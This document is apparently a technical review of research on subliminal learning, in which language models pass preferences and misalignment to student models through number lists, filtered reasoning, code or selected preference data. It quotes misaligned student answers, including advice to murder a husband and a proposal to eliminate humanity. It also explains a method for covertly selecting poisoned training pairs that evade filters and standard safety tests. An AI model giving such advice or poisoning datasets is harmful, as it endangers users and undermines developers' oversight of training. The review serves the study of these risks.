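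Training on number lists might change a model's favourite animal whatever the teacher likes, so the student is compared with a control student trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite. In Nature Asia's press summary, *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), GPT-4.1 students name the teacher's favourite animal or tree over 60% of the time, against 12% for the control. Li, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ghost Outputs Teach*, repeated the experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The model chose cats in 3.1% of 2,000 answers before training and in 91.1% afterwards, about as often as the teacher did. The control student chose them in 2.9%.

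Results are less consistent than these figures suggest. Nief and colleagues note that the original experiments in open models found transfer for only four animals (cats, penguins, pandas and phoenixes). Transfer also depends heavily on the LoRA settings. In online discussion of the paper, the *Subliminal Learning* team said that they couldn't transmit wealth-seeking behaviour at all, and that a student trained on owl numbers may start to like other birds too.

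These students may also have just become more likely to produce the word "owl", rather than coming to prefer owls. A reader in the same discussion trained a GPT-4.1 nano student on owl numbers and asked for its *least* favourite animal. The student's probability of answering "owl" was 1.05%, compared with less than 0.0005% for the starting model. The word also became more likely when the reader asked for any three-letter word. So some of the measured preference is probably a general increase in the word's probability. That cannot explain all of it, because students also answer in character, as in "Purrfect! Cats, of course!", quoted by Nief and colleagues. Misalignment is a better test because no single word expresses it.

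### Passing on misalignment

Cloud and colleagues repeated the number experiment with a misaligned teacher. They applied the same strict format and removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but the student still became misaligned. Live Science reports two answers from misaligned students: a proposal to end suffering by eliminating humanity, and advice to a user who was fed up with her husband to murder him in his sleep.

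In a more realistic version, a teacher that had become misaligned after training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems. Cloud and colleagues kept only the reasoning that reached the correct answer and contained nothing misaligned. Students trained on it became misaligned even though the filter had removed everything a reader would object to, while students of several aligned teachers did not. Companies commonly train models on filtered reasoning of this kind. Nature Asia reports that code can also transmit the animal and tree preferences, and Askin and colleagues include code among the carriers of misalignment.

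Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) ran an independent test with human judges in *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable*. They used a system prompt to instruct a teacher model to be evil, then trained student models only on its number lists. They asked each student 300 open-ended questions. Three language models and five people, who did not know which student had written which answer, judged whether the answers were unsafe.

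| Number lists in the training data | Unsafe answers, LLM judges | Unsafe answers, human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Control student | 2.0% | 3.3% |
| 10,000 | 10.7% | 11.7% |
| 20,000 | 23.0% | 25.3% |
| 40,000 | 33.7% | 38.0% |

Judge error is a serious problem elsewhere in this field, so it matters that people found slightly more harm here than the model judges did. The effect also grows with dataset size, so a developer who trained a trial model on a small sample would see only a fraction of the eventual effect. A standard safety test could miss it altogether, because the students were still about as likely as before to open with a refusal when Dong and colleagues gave them plainly harmful requests. The change appeared in their opinions and advice on open questions.

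A teacher can pass on misalignment without writing the training text. Askin and colleagues had a misaligned teacher only score the students' own responses to harmless prompts, and misalignment transferred more strongly than when the students trained on the teacher's responses.

### Hidden meaning or hidden statistics

The number lists may refer to the trait in ways that the filters were too crude to catch. In *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation*, Hadley and Gultepe (2026) give the example of a teacher that loves cats and might write more nines because people say cats have nine lives. They call such a signal semantic because it relies on associations that the model learned from human text. A non-semantic signal relies on accidental connections inside one particular model. The distinction matters for data screening because a better reader could in principle catch a semantic signal.

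Cloud and colleagues looked for such an association. They prompted language models to identify the trait from the data, but the models could not do so reliably. They also tried in-context learning, in which a model reads the examples in its prompt instead of training on them, and this failed too. They read many examples themselves and saw no sign of the traits. The in-context result is the most informative, because a model can fail to pick up a trait from reading the lists that it would acquire by training on them. Still, a sufficiently faint association could escape all of these checks.

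Shuffling the numbers within each response tests more directly whether extra nines carry the love of cats, because it changes the order of the numbers but not how often each appears. Shuffling sharply weakened transfer, and Hadley and Gultepe describe the signal as destroyed. Dong and colleagues found something similar with mathematical skill. Students learned to solve more word problems from the number lists of a teacher trained on such problems, but improved much less if the lists no longer matched the prompts that had produced them. So the signal seems to depend much more on which number the teacher writes in which context than on how often it writes each number.

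The strongest evidence comes from changing the student. Number lists from a GPT-4.1 nano teacher gave the trait to GPT-4.1 nano students but not to Qwen2.5 students, even though an association between nines and cats should be learnable by any model trained on human text. Cloud and colleagues also report that traits did not pass between GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-4.1 nano. These three models tokenize text the same way, so differences in tokenization don't explain those failures.

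GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o were the one exception, passing traits to each other. Cloud and colleagues think this is because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint (a saved set of weights), which would make the exception support the rule. They have since softened the rule a little. The 2025 abstract, quoted in Language Log's *Like learning physics by watching Einstein do yoga* (2025), reports no effect between different base models. The version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, states that transfer requires the same base model or a "behaviourally matched" one. Dong and colleagues have also found weaker transfer between model families, so the signal may not be entirely specific to one set of weights.

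Hadley and Gultepe tested the non-semantic account by adding random noise to a model's weights, as much as it could take while still following instructions. They then used the damaged model as both teacher and student. They reasoned that noise should drown out learned associations but add accidental connections. Transfer became 1.9 times as strong in Gemma 2B and 1.3 times as strong in Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over ten sets of noise. This fits the non-semantic account, but any kind of fine-tuning may shift a damaged model more easily. Training the damaged model on text that openly praises owls would help distinguish the two explanations.

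This makes "subliminal" a slightly unfortunate name. As Language Log points out, psychologists use the word for stimuli that people could interpret normally if the stimuli were strong enough to perceive consciously. As far as anyone can tell, the number lists contain no message about owls.

### The theorem

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem that shows why imitation on unrelated inputs can pass on a trait. It concerns a network's logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities, and makes three assumptions:

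- The teacher and student start with the same weights, $\theta_0$.
- The teacher takes one sufficiently small gradient step to reduce some loss $L_T$, for example its error in predicting the sentence "My favorite animal is the owl".
- The student takes one small gradient step to match the teacher's logits. The inputs can be anything, but nobody filters the teacher's outputs.

The conclusion is that the student's step cannot increase $L_T$. It reduces $L_T$ unless the two steps are exactly at right angles.

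Madl (2026), in *Channel Location Constrains the Auditability of Subliminal Learning*, sets out the key approximation. Let $u = -\nabla L_T(\theta_0)$ be the direction of the teacher's step, so that its weights become $\theta_0 + \varepsilon u$. Let $J(x)$ be the matrix that records how each logit on input $x$ responds to each weight. The teacher's logits then change by about $\varepsilon J(x)u$. A student that minimises half the squared difference between its logits and the teacher's moves in the direction

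$$s \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[J(x)^\top J(x)\big]\,u,$$

where $\mathbb{E}_x$ is the average over the inputs. The inner product of the two directions is

$$s \cdot u \approx \varepsilon\,\mathbb{E}_x\,\|J(x)u\|^2 \ge 0.$$

An average of squares cannot be negative, so a student step of size $\alpha$, which changes $L_T$ by about $-\alpha\, s \cdot u$, lowers the loss or leaves it unchanged. The choice of inputs affects only how far the loss falls. In this approximation, the inner product is zero only if the teacher's training left its logits on those inputs unchanged, in which case the student has nothing to copy.

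An invented model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows how this works. Its score for "owl" is $a + b$, and its score for a certain number is $a - 3b$. Training the teacher to say "owl" raises both weights by one small unit, so its score for the number falls by 2 units. The student is trained only to match that fall. Gradient descent moves its $a$ and $b$ in proportion to $-2$ and $+6$, so its score for "owl" rises by 4 on the same scale.

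A student with different starting weights might have a score for the number that responds to the weights as $2a - b$. To copy the same fall of 2, it moves $a$ by $-4$ and $b$ by $+2$, and its score for "owl" drops by 2. The guarantee depends on the first student undoing the same accidental link between owls and the number that the teacher's training used. With a different link, the student's "owl" score can rise or fall.

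### Learning digits from noise

The clearest demonstration uses a small image classifier trained on MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. *Covert Trait Propagation Is Representation Alignment* (Chauhan and Shah, 2026) describes a version with ten outputs for the digits and three that stand for nothing. The teacher learns to classify digits with the first ten outputs. The student starts from the same random weights and learns to match the teacher's three meaningless outputs, using only images of random noise. The student's ten digit outputs receive no training.

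The student then classified 54.3% of real digits correctly, where guessing would give 10%. In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) averaged 55.28% over 100 runs, with single runs ranging from 26% to 76%. Li, Ying and colleagues reached 75.16% with a different network, but accuracy fell to 9.52% when the student started from other random weights.

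All 13 outputs depend on the same hidden layers, and the student learns by changing those layers. When Li, Ying and colleagues froze the hidden layers, accuracy stayed at the level of an untrained network, but it reached 73.11% when they froze the output layers instead. The student also learns to reproduce its own teacher's behaviour, including its errors. Madl trained teachers on scrambled labels, so that they systematically labelled each digit as a different one, and the students made the same substitutions.

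Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues set a precedent years earlier by showing that a student model could learn to recognise threes without seeing one, by matching a teacher's scores on images of the other digits. But that student trained on real digits, and the teacher's scores covered every digit, including three, so it had relevant evidence to learn from. Cloud and colleagues trained a student without real digits or digit scores.

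### What the theorem says about long training

The theorem covers only one training step, but real training takes thousands. After the first step, the student is no longer at the starting point it shared with the teacher, so the inner product could turn negative.

In the digit classifier, Kitkana and Arora compared the student's imitation gradient at each step with the gradient that would improve its digit classification. The cosine between the two was positive on 78% of steps but averaged only 0.0075, so they were almost at right angles. Kitkana and Arora then removed the part of the imitation gradient that lay along the classification gradient whenever the two pointed in a similar direction. The student matched the meaningless outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10.14%. In this network, at least, a very small alignment repeated over many steps accounts for essentially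 all of what the student learned about classifying digits.

Li, Ying and colleagues offer a reason why the bias lasts. They split the student's change at each step into three parts. One part has the same form as in the theorem, so it is never negative. The other two come from the drift of the weights and from the teacher's other training examples, and they treat both as noise that averages out over time. This assumption is plausible and fits the measurements, but nobody has proved it for long training in general.

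Subliminal learning fails if training moves the teacher's weights too far from the starting point it shares with the student. Chauhan and Shah trained teachers with larger and larger steps. At a learning rate of 0.001, the teacher classified 96.2% of digits correctly and its student 49.9%. At 0.01, the teacher's accuracy was still 94.8%, but the student's was 10.4%, which is chance. The three meaningless outputs still contained nearly as much information about the digits as before, but the student could no longer use it. The theorem requires a "sufficiently small" step without specifying how small, and the threshold that Chauhan and Shah found applies only to their network.

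The gap between the theorem and the experiments is wider for language models. Cloud and colleagues acknowledge that their students learn from sampled text rather than logits, and that the text is filtered, neither of which the theorem covers. The teacher in the main owl experiment has also taken no gradient step. It has the same weights as the student and a different system prompt, so the displacement $u$ that the proof relies on doesn't exist, and the theorem is at best an analogy for prompted teachers. Cloud and colleagues also got the effect with teachers fine-tuned to prefer an animal, which fit the theorem better.

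### What the theorem says about specific behaviours

The guarantee applies only to the loss used to train the teacher. If the teacher was trained on the sentence about owls, the student gets no worse at predicting that sentence, but it won't necessarily get better at praising owls in a poem.

This limitation is more serious for misalignment. The teacher that wrote the mathematical reasoning had trained on insecure code, so even on the most generous reading, the theorem predicts only that its students become more likely to write insecure code. Predicting that they will recommend murder also requires emergent misalignment, which needs its own explanation.

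A critic in the discussion of *Subliminal Learning* objected that the theorem is too weak to explain the experiments. It shows only that transfer cannot be negative, so someone who knew only the theorem could still reasonably expect training on number lists to leave a student's responses about owls almost unchanged. Cloud and colleagues agreed that they would not have predicted their own results from it. They replied that ruling out negative transfer is still informative, and that the inner products in the proof do measure the amount of transfer for anyone able to compute them. Both sides seem logically right to me, but only the critic's point matters in practice, because a developer cannot use a theorem that allows any amount of transfer from zero upwards to decide which datasets to worry about.

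Subliminal learning can be imprecise. Dong and colleagues gave each teacher model a preference for one of 16 animals, then tested whether the student's preference for that animal increased more than its preference for any other candidate. With 1,000 number lists, this happened for only two of the 16 animals. Students of teachers that preferred tigers tended to favour lions, and students of teachers that preferred dolphins tended to favour whales. With 40,000 lists, the intended animal showed the largest increase in 14 cases. Repeating the same lists did not have this effect. When the researchers held the total amount of training fixed, the results improved with the number of different lists.

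### Whether a closer subject carries more

The subject of the data may still affect how much of a trait a student acquires. Cloud and colleagues expect that a student trained to imitate the replies of a teacher with a preference for owls to "My favorite animal is" would acquire more of that preference than one trained on numbers. This is very likely, since the replies would mention owls.

Without such open mentions, topical similarity can matter little. Li, Ying and colleagues replaced the noise images in the digit experiment with real handwritten digits, and still trained the student to match only the meaningless outputs. The student learned less about digits from these images than from noise. The researchers argue that digit images activate only a narrow part of the network's hidden layers, whereas noise activates more of them and so reveals more of what the teacher's training changed.

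They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B. Students of a cat-loving teacher expressed its preference in 90.8% of answers after training on number lists and in 34.3% after training on replies to medical questions, compared with 3.2% with no bias. This is weaker evidence about topical similarity than the digit images, because medicine is no closer to cats than numbers are, and medical replies also differ from number lists in length and style. Their third carrier, random gibberish, also fits the explanation poorly. It should exercise at least as much of the model as number lists do, but it passed on the preference in only 63.1% of answers.

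## The case that transfer follows the direction in which data push a model

Number lists passed on a love of cats better than medical replies or gibberish did, and nobody could have predicted this from the subjects of the data. On the third view, each training example pushes the model's internals slightly in some direction, and the sum of those pushes determines what transfers. If the sum points towards a trait, the model acquires it, whatever the examples are about.

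Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, 2026) look for this direction in a model's activations, while Aden-Ali, Golowich and colleagues (*Subliminal Effects in Your Data*, 2026) look for it in the probabilities a model gives to whole responses.

### The teacher's vector and the student's

Blank and colleagues argue that a system prompt such as "You love cats" changes the teacher model much as a steering vector would, and that training a student model on numbers the teacher generates builds a similar vector into the student. They call this steering vector distillation.

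To test the idea, they measured both vectors. Let $h_0(s, x)$ be the starting model's activation on a request for numbers $x$ under system prompt $s$, and let $h_1(s, x)$ be the trained student's. Averaging over many such requests gives

$$v_{\text{teacher}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_0(\text{cats}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral}, x)\big],$$

$$v_{\text{student}} = \mathbb{E}_x\big[h_1(\text{neutral}, x) - h_0(\text{neutral}, x)\big].$$

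The first is the average change that the cat prompt makes to the starting model, and the second is the average change that fine-tuning makes without that prompt. The two need not agree by definition, but the cosine between them rose steadily over the first 1,000 training steps. For students of a neutral teacher, it stayed at about 0.1. Some of the agreement could come from the number-writing task that all the students share, so Blank and colleagues also subtracted the average vector across traits. The teacher's and student's vectors for the same trait still had a high cosine, while their vectors for different traits were typically close to perpendicular.

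### Adding and removing the vector

The two vectors might be aligned without either one causing the transfer, so Blank and colleagues intervened on each of them. They removed $v_{\text{teacher}}$ from the activations of a cat-prompted teacher while it wrote its numbers. Students trained on those numbers acquired almost none of the preference, even though the teacher still had the prompt. The researchers then dropped the prompt and added $v_{\text{teacher}}$ to the starting model instead, and students trained on its numbers came to prefer cats.

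Adding $v_{\text{student}}$ to the starting model raised its preference for cats without any training. In a trained student, resetting the activations along $v_{\text{student}}$ to their values in the starting model removed over half of the preference. The results were similar when the training data were code or paraphrased text, and when the teacher had learned its preference by fine-tuning. Students of the fine-tuned teacher chose cats 19.2% of the time. Adding their vector to the starting model reproduced 58% of that preference, and removing it from the students eliminated more than 80%.

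Removing the vector from the teacher is the most persuasive of these tests because it shows that the prompt's influence on the numbers depends on the vector, while the additions show only that a vector can carry the trait. But Blank and colleagues chose the layers and strengths separately for each test. In Qwen2.5-7B, for example, they added the teacher's vector at one layer at triple strength but removed it at every layer, a much more drastic change. They also accept that the vector doesn't explain everything, since adding it to Qwen doesn't reproduce the full effect of training, and the results became less clear when they trained for ten passes through the data instead of two.

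### How a vector with a meaning leaves meaningless traces

A vector added to a model's activations affects everything the model computes afterwards. The filter removes semantic effects, such as more talk of cats, but leaves non-semantic effects in the data, such as a slightly higher probability of 417 after 232.

The remaining effects are still evidence of the vector. Blank and colleagues gave the starting model its cat vector, without the cat prompt, and measured how well it predicted the teacher's numbers. The model's average loss per token fell from 0.727 to 0.682, about a third of the improvement from restoring the prompt. A student can therefore predict the numbers better by shifting its activations along the vector, and the same shift then affects its answers about animals.

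The theory implies that a student should learn any vector used to steer its teacher, even one that corresponds to no trait. To check this, Blank and colleagues steered teachers with random vectors. The students' activations moved in the corresponding directions, and the students got better at predicting the numbers the steered teachers generated. Vectors for baby talk and Gen Z slang had little effect on the teachers' own style, and the students learned those vectors too without picking up the style. A student can therefore learn a direction without acquiring a visible trait, because the trait also depends on what the direction does in that model.

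### Which traits transfer, and to which models

If this is right, traits that steer a model well should transfer well. Blank and colleagues extracted steering vectors for 16 animals, measured how often each vector made Qwen2.5-7B name its animal, and separately trained a student for each animal. The correlation between steering rate and transfer rate was 0.752. Raccoons, rabbits, giraffes and frogs had a steering rate of zero, and none of them transferred. Peacocks steered well but transferred only after longer training. Steering success also predicted transfer in Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B.

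With 16 animals, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.4 to 0.9. The forecast also requires knowing the teacher's prompt, so it can help predict which of a teacher's known traits will spread, but it doesn't help with a dataset of unknown origin. And the student may express a related trait instead of the teacher's own, a pattern that *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) records in a trait-transfer matrix.

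When steered too strongly, the models named the animal even when asked for their *least* favourite. For Llama and OLMo, Blank and colleagues therefore counted only steering strengths at which this happened less than 10% of the time. This helps to separate a real preference for the animal from a mere tendency to name it. The usual experiments cannot separate the two because, as *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) points out, their teachers always like the animal.

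The account also explains why traits rarely pass between different models. A Qwen2.5-7B student of a Qwen2.5-7B teacher chose cats 67.7% of the time, up from 2.0%. An OLMo student trained on the same kind of data chose them 1.7% of the time, up from 1.5%. Even in other sizes of Qwen2.5, the rate changed by no more than a few points, and the largest change was a decrease.

OLMo has its own cat vector, but steering along it causes different accidental changes in OLMo's numbers from those in Qwen's. Blank and colleagues found that steering OLMo along its own trait vectors made Qwen's numbers harder for it to predict, so training OLMo on those numbers should not push it towards cats. When both models were variants of OLMo-3-7B, steering with the vectors made each better at predicting the other's data, though the improvement was smaller for numbers than for ordinary text.

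### Why the optimiser matters

A dataset pushes a model weakly along the teacher's vector. Whether that push builds up depends on the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes. Plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD) moves each weight in proportion to its gradient. Adam, the usual choice for language models, divides each weight's step by the typical size of that weight's recent gradients.

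Suppose one weight's gradient swings between +100 and −100 while another's is always 0.1. SGD must take small steps to keep the first weight from swinging too far, so the second barely moves. Adam gives both weights steps of similar size. The first weight's steps mostly cancel, while the second moves steadily in one direction.

Something like this seems to happen in subliminal learning. A small number of LoRA weights have very large gradients. Students trained with SGD didn't acquire the preference, even when Blank and colleagues adjusted the learning rate to reach a training loss similar to Adam's. The preference appeared when they froze the 10% of weights with the largest gradients and gave all the others the same step scale, so Adam seems to help mainly by stopping a few weights from dominating. Nief and colleagues obtained subliminal learning with carefully tuned SGD, but Blank and colleagues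 could not reproduce that result, and in their experiments the preference also appeared only under low-rank training.

The handwritten-digit classifier behaves differently, since it learns from its teacher under plain SGD. The nearest equivalent to a steering vector in such a network is a change to its bias terms, the constants that each layer adds. When Blank and colleagues trained only the bias terms, the student's accuracy stayed close to chance. Steering vectors therefore don't explain the example that most closely fits Cloud and colleagues' theorem.

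### A dispute about prompted teachers

Hadley and Gultepe accept this account only in part. They gave some teachers a preference with a steering vector and others with a system prompt, using Gemma 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. Students of the steered teachers imitated the vector. The average change in their activations had a sharp peak in similarity to it at the layer steered in the teacher, and the words most closely associated with that change were "cats" and its variants. Students of the prompted teachers showed no such peak, although their preferences changed at least as much.

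Hadley and Gultepe then froze the student's weights and trained only a steering vector on the numbers. This worked better than LoRA when the data came from steered teachers, but failed when the data came from prompted teachers. They conclude that a prompt changes activations at every layer and position in ways that no single vector can reproduce.

Some of the disagreement may come from measurement. Hadley and Gultepe extracted their cat vector from the request "Tell me about cat", whereas Blank and colleagues measured the cat prompt's effect while the model was writing numbers. These could be quite different directions. That doesn't explain why the trained vector failed, because training could have found any direction. However, Hadley and Gultepe applied that vector at only one layer, while the settings Blank and colleagues list for Qwen add the student's vector at every layer. Training one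 vector per layer on the same prompted data would help resolve the disagreement.

In *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026) suggest that transfer also depends on how the student is trained. They searched for the system prompt that would make a set of number lists most predictable, and in 18 of 20 runs the prompt they recovered named the teacher's favourite animal. The search also worked on lists from which students had learned no preference. Two Llama models that had barely responded to the standard training acquired preferences when Hu and colleagues added 16 meaningless tokens to the student's system prompt, or trained only the vectors that represent its input tokens. In those cases the data already contained the push, but the standard training had little effect. A trait that fails to transfer in one experiment may therefore transfer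 in another with the same data.

### How weak correlations add up

Aden-Ali and colleagues leave activations aside and consider only what a model outputs. Imagine an enormous table for a model $M$, with a row for every system prompt $s$ and a column for every pair of user prompt $p$ and response $r$. Each cell contains the logarithm of the probability that the model gives to $r$. They assume that this table has approximately low rank, which means that one vector for each row and one for each column are enough to reproduce it:

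$$\log \Pr\nolimits_M[r \mid p, s] \approx \phi(s) \cdot \psi(p, r).$$

The vectors have around 10,000 entries, which is low only compared with the size of the table. Syla and Li (2026) write in lecture notes also titled *Subliminal Effects in Your Data* that earlier measurements found this structure across a range of modern language models. The structure is absent in an untrained model and emerges during pretraining.

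Let $\varnothing$ stand for an empty system prompt. A prompt $s$ such as "You really love owls" then corresponds to the direction $v_s = \phi(s) - \phi(\varnothing)$. Subtracting one row of the table from the other gives

$$\log \Pr\nolimits_M[r \mid p, s] - \log \Pr\nolimits_M[r \mid p] \approx v_s \cdot \psi(p, r).$$

The left-hand side is positive if the owl prompt makes the response more likely. The response doesn't have to mention owls.

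Now fine-tune the model, with no system prompt, on examples $(p_1, r_1), \dots, (p_n, r_n)$. Training makes the sum of their log probabilities as large as it can, and for the fine-tuned model $M'$ that sum is approximately

$$\phi_{M'}(\varnothing) \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(p_i, r_i).$$

Syla and Li assume that fine-tuning leaves the $\psi$ vectors almost unchanged and mainly moves $\phi(\varnothing)$. The model then moves in the direction of the summed examples, and its movement towards owls is proportional to

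$$v_s \cdot \sum_{i=1}^{n} \psi(p_i, r_i) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_s \cdot \psi(p_i, r_i).$$

Each term can be tiny. Suppose the terms average 0.05 but vary randomly from example to example with a standard deviation of 1. Over 100 examples, the expected total is 5, but chance typically shifts the total by about 10 in either direction, so the dataset looks neutral. Over 10,000 examples, the expected total is 500 and chance shifts it by only about 100. Someone who inspects a small sample could miss a push that dominates training on the full dataset.

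Subliminal learning is a special case. If an owl-prompted teacher writes the responses, the average term is positive, because the teacher tends to produce responses that its prompt makes more likely. But the derivation doesn't predict how far the model will move. Taken literally, it would let the training objective grow without limit as $\phi_{M'}(\varnothing)$ gets longer, which real probabilities cannot do.

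### Finding a hidden push in ordinary data

If weak correlations are enough, a teacher doesn't need to write any data, because most large datasets will contain some examples that lean slightly towards owls, and someone could select those. Aden-Ali and colleagues call their method for doing this logit-linear selection.

They apply it to preference data, in which each prompt $p$ comes with a preferred response $r^+$ and a rejected response $r^-$. Their training method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. The score for a pair is

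$$\Delta = \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid p, s] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid p, s]\big) - \big(\log \Pr[r^+ \mid p] - \log \Pr[r^- \mid p]\big).$$

The score measures how much the system prompt widens the preferred response's lead in log probability over the other response. For example, if the preferred response has a log probability of −40 and the other has −42, the lead is 2. If the owl prompt changes these to −40.5 and −42.8, the lead becomes 2.3 and the pair scores 0.3.

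Under the low-rank assumption, $\Delta$ is approximately $v_s$ multiplied by the difference between the two responses' vectors. Suppose $v_s = (1, 0, 0)$ and three pairs have these differences:

| Pair | Difference vector | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | (0.3, 4, −2) | 0.3 |
| B | (0.2, −4, 2) | 0.2 |
| C | (−0.4, 1, 3) | −0.4 |

None of the pairs points mainly towards owls. Pair A has a cosine of only 0.07 with $v_s$, because it mostly reflects whatever the second and third entries represent. But A and B add up to (0.5, 0, 0), which points exactly along $v_s$. Adding C gives (0.1, 1, 3), whose cosine with $v_s$ is 0.03. Real examples never cancel this exactly, but with enough of them the unrelated parts tend to cancel while the small shared part accumulates.

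According to the Stanford seminar presentation *Subliminal Effects* (2026), the method adjusts each score for response length, discards negative scores and keeps the highest-scoring fraction of the pairs.

### Animals, languages and an evil ruler

Shetty (2026), one of the method's inventors, describes the experiments in *Subliminal Effects in Your Data and the Theory Behind Them*. The researchers used a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model to score the pairs in Tulu 2.5, a public dataset for training helpful assistants. They removed pairs directly related to the target behaviour, kept the top-scoring tenth, and trained student models on those pairs without a system prompt.

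For the animal preferences, the researchers removed every example that mentioned the animal. The students then answered ten general-knowledge questions 100 times each, and the researchers counted how often the animal appeared. One student's budgeting advice included a warning about "the elephant in the bushes", meaning large unexpected bills. For the language test, the researchers restricted the training data to English, and the system prompt told the scoring model to reply only in a chosen language. For misalignment, the system prompt described an evil ruler who wants to subordinate humanity.

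All three kinds of behaviour appeared in the students, including those from other model families. The language result is the most striking, because a hint that the filter missed can't easily explain why a model trained on English text would answer in Spanish. The misalignment result is weaker evidence of a broad change, because one of the test questions is about how the model would handle challenges to its authority as ruler of a kingdom, which closely resembles the system prompt used for selection.

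Hu and colleagues have since applied the method independently. They used a much smaller OLMo model to select 25,000 of 740,000 pairs to convey either sycophancy or misalignment, then trained five students on each selection. Four of the students were unrelated to the OLMo model. Both traits increased relative to the starting models and to students trained on randomly chosen pairs.

This transfer between unrelated models does not occur with number lists. Aden-Ali and colleagues predicted it by assuming that different models have roughly the same $\psi$ vectors, so an example that leans towards owls in one model also does in another. If that assumption held for all text, number lists would also work across models. It probably holds better for ordinary language, where models learn similar associations, than for arbitrary numbers. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) cites work consistent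 with this, in which natural-language carriers passed a trait between different architectures.

The experiments also don't prove that selection works because of low rank. The score uses only ordinary probabilities, and one might expect training a model on choices an owl-loving model would favour to make it more like that model. The Stanford presentation ends with the question of whether low rank or something else is responsible. *Subliminal learning happens at every rank* reports that transfer increases with LoRA rank for selected preference data but decreases for number lists, so the two effects may have less in common than the theory suggests.

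### Explanations based on single tokens

Zur, Loftus and colleagues looked for the signal in particular tokens. In *It's Owl in the Numbers*, they propose that some pairs of tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of one raises the probability of the other. A model has tens of thousands of tokens but represents them with vectors only a few thousand numbers long, so the vectors cannot all be at right angles to one another. If the vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap, a teacher model that favours owls will write "087" slightly too often, and a student model that learns to write "087" will also become more likely to write "owl".

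The best evidence from Zur and colleagues comes from prompting, without any training. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23, the probability that it named the cat as its favourite animal rose from 1% to 90%. Prompting worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 for subliminal learning, and the two methods succeeded and failed on several of the same animals. For most animals, the entangled numbers also appeared unusually often in the teacher's lists. When the researchers kept improbable tokens out of the training data, transfer of the owl preference in GPT-4.1 nano fell from 60% to about 28%.

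The shuffling experiment of Cloud and colleagues is a serious problem for this account. A commenter on *It's Owl in the Numbers* noted that shuffling preserves every "087" but removes most of the transfer. Others pointed out that Zur and colleagues hadn't measured whether the vectors for "owl" and "087" overlap. A lack of room to keep all token vectors fully separate doesn't imply much overlap, since two random vectors with 4,000 entries typically have a cosine of about 0.016. Blank and colleagues also report that Schrodi and colleagues still found subliminal learning after excluding entangled tokens from training.

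Schrodi and colleagues attribute most of the signal to divergence tokens instead. These are the points in a list where teachers with different favourite animals would write different numbers. If an owl-loving teacher would continue with 5 and a cat-loving teacher with 7, the number is evidence of which one wrote the list, whereas a number both would write is not. Divergence tokens are a small fraction of the total but account for a disproportionate share of what the student learns.

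This fits the shuffling result, because whether a token is a divergence token depends on the tokens before it. But it only identifies where the signal is. It doesn't explain why learning to write 5 at that point should make a student prefer owls. Blank and colleagues make this criticism, and their account could explain the link. Divergence tokens would be the places where the teacher's vector changes the prediction, so learning the vector would improve the student's predictions most there.

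### Whether misaligned models share a direction

Predicting harm this way requires knowing which direction is harmful. Ideally, all misaligned models would share one direction, so a developer could measure how far any dataset pushes a model along it.

In 2025 Soligo and colleagues reported something close to this. They took models that had become misaligned after training on different datasets and extracted a direction from each model by comparing average activations. According to Li and colleagues, the cosines between these directions were mostly above 0.8, and intervening along them could induce or reduce misalignment. Unrelated directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always nearly perpendicular, so with cosines this high, the different datasets must have changed the models in much the same way.

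Using Olmo-3.1-32B and Qwen2.5-32B, Li and colleagues reproduced the agreement for advice and chat datasets, then tested code datasets. Some of the code datasets were advice or chat datasets rewritten as Python functions that expressed the same bad medical advice or unpopular tastes in art and music.

| Model | Training data compared | Average cosine | Range across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo | medical advice and financial advice | 0.77 | 0.73 to 0.82 |
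| Olmo | medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 | −0.10 to 0.02 |
| Olmo | financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 | 0.09 to 0.37 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes | 0.80 | 0.74 to 0.86 |
| Qwen | medical advice and the same advice as code | 0.46 | 0.36 to 0.63 |
| Qwen | medical advice and unpopular tastes as code | −0.12 | −0.31 to −0.06 |

By this measure, bad medical advice is more similar to a fondness for out-of-tune recorders than to the same medical advice written as code. So the agreement Soligo and colleagues found is real, but it does not extend to all misaligned models.

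Noise may account for part of the gap. Training data in code format usually produce less misalignment, so there are probably fewer harmful answers from which to estimate a direction. If two estimates each have a cosine of 0.5 with the same true direction, and their errors are unrelated, the cosine between them will be about 0.25. Repeating the extraction on separate halves of the answers would show how noisy each estimate is.

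Noise is a less convincing explanation for the results when Li and colleagues removed these directions from a model. An Olmo model trained on bad medical advice gave misaligned answers 4.48% of the time. Removing its own misalignment direction reduced this to 1.30%, but removing the insecure-code model's direction instead increased it to 15.28%. If the two models shared a direction, removing it should have reduced the rate. This result comes from one model and one layer, and removing a random direction in the same way would show whether the increase has anything to do with insecure code.

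The same kind of direction also predicted harm unreliably when Li and colleagues made small changes to the test prompts. In Qwen3.5-27B trained on insecure code, its correlation with harm was 0.69 for prompts with random tokens added but only 0.15 for paraphrased prompts. In Gemma-3-27B trained on the same data, the correlation for prompts with random tokens was −0.06.

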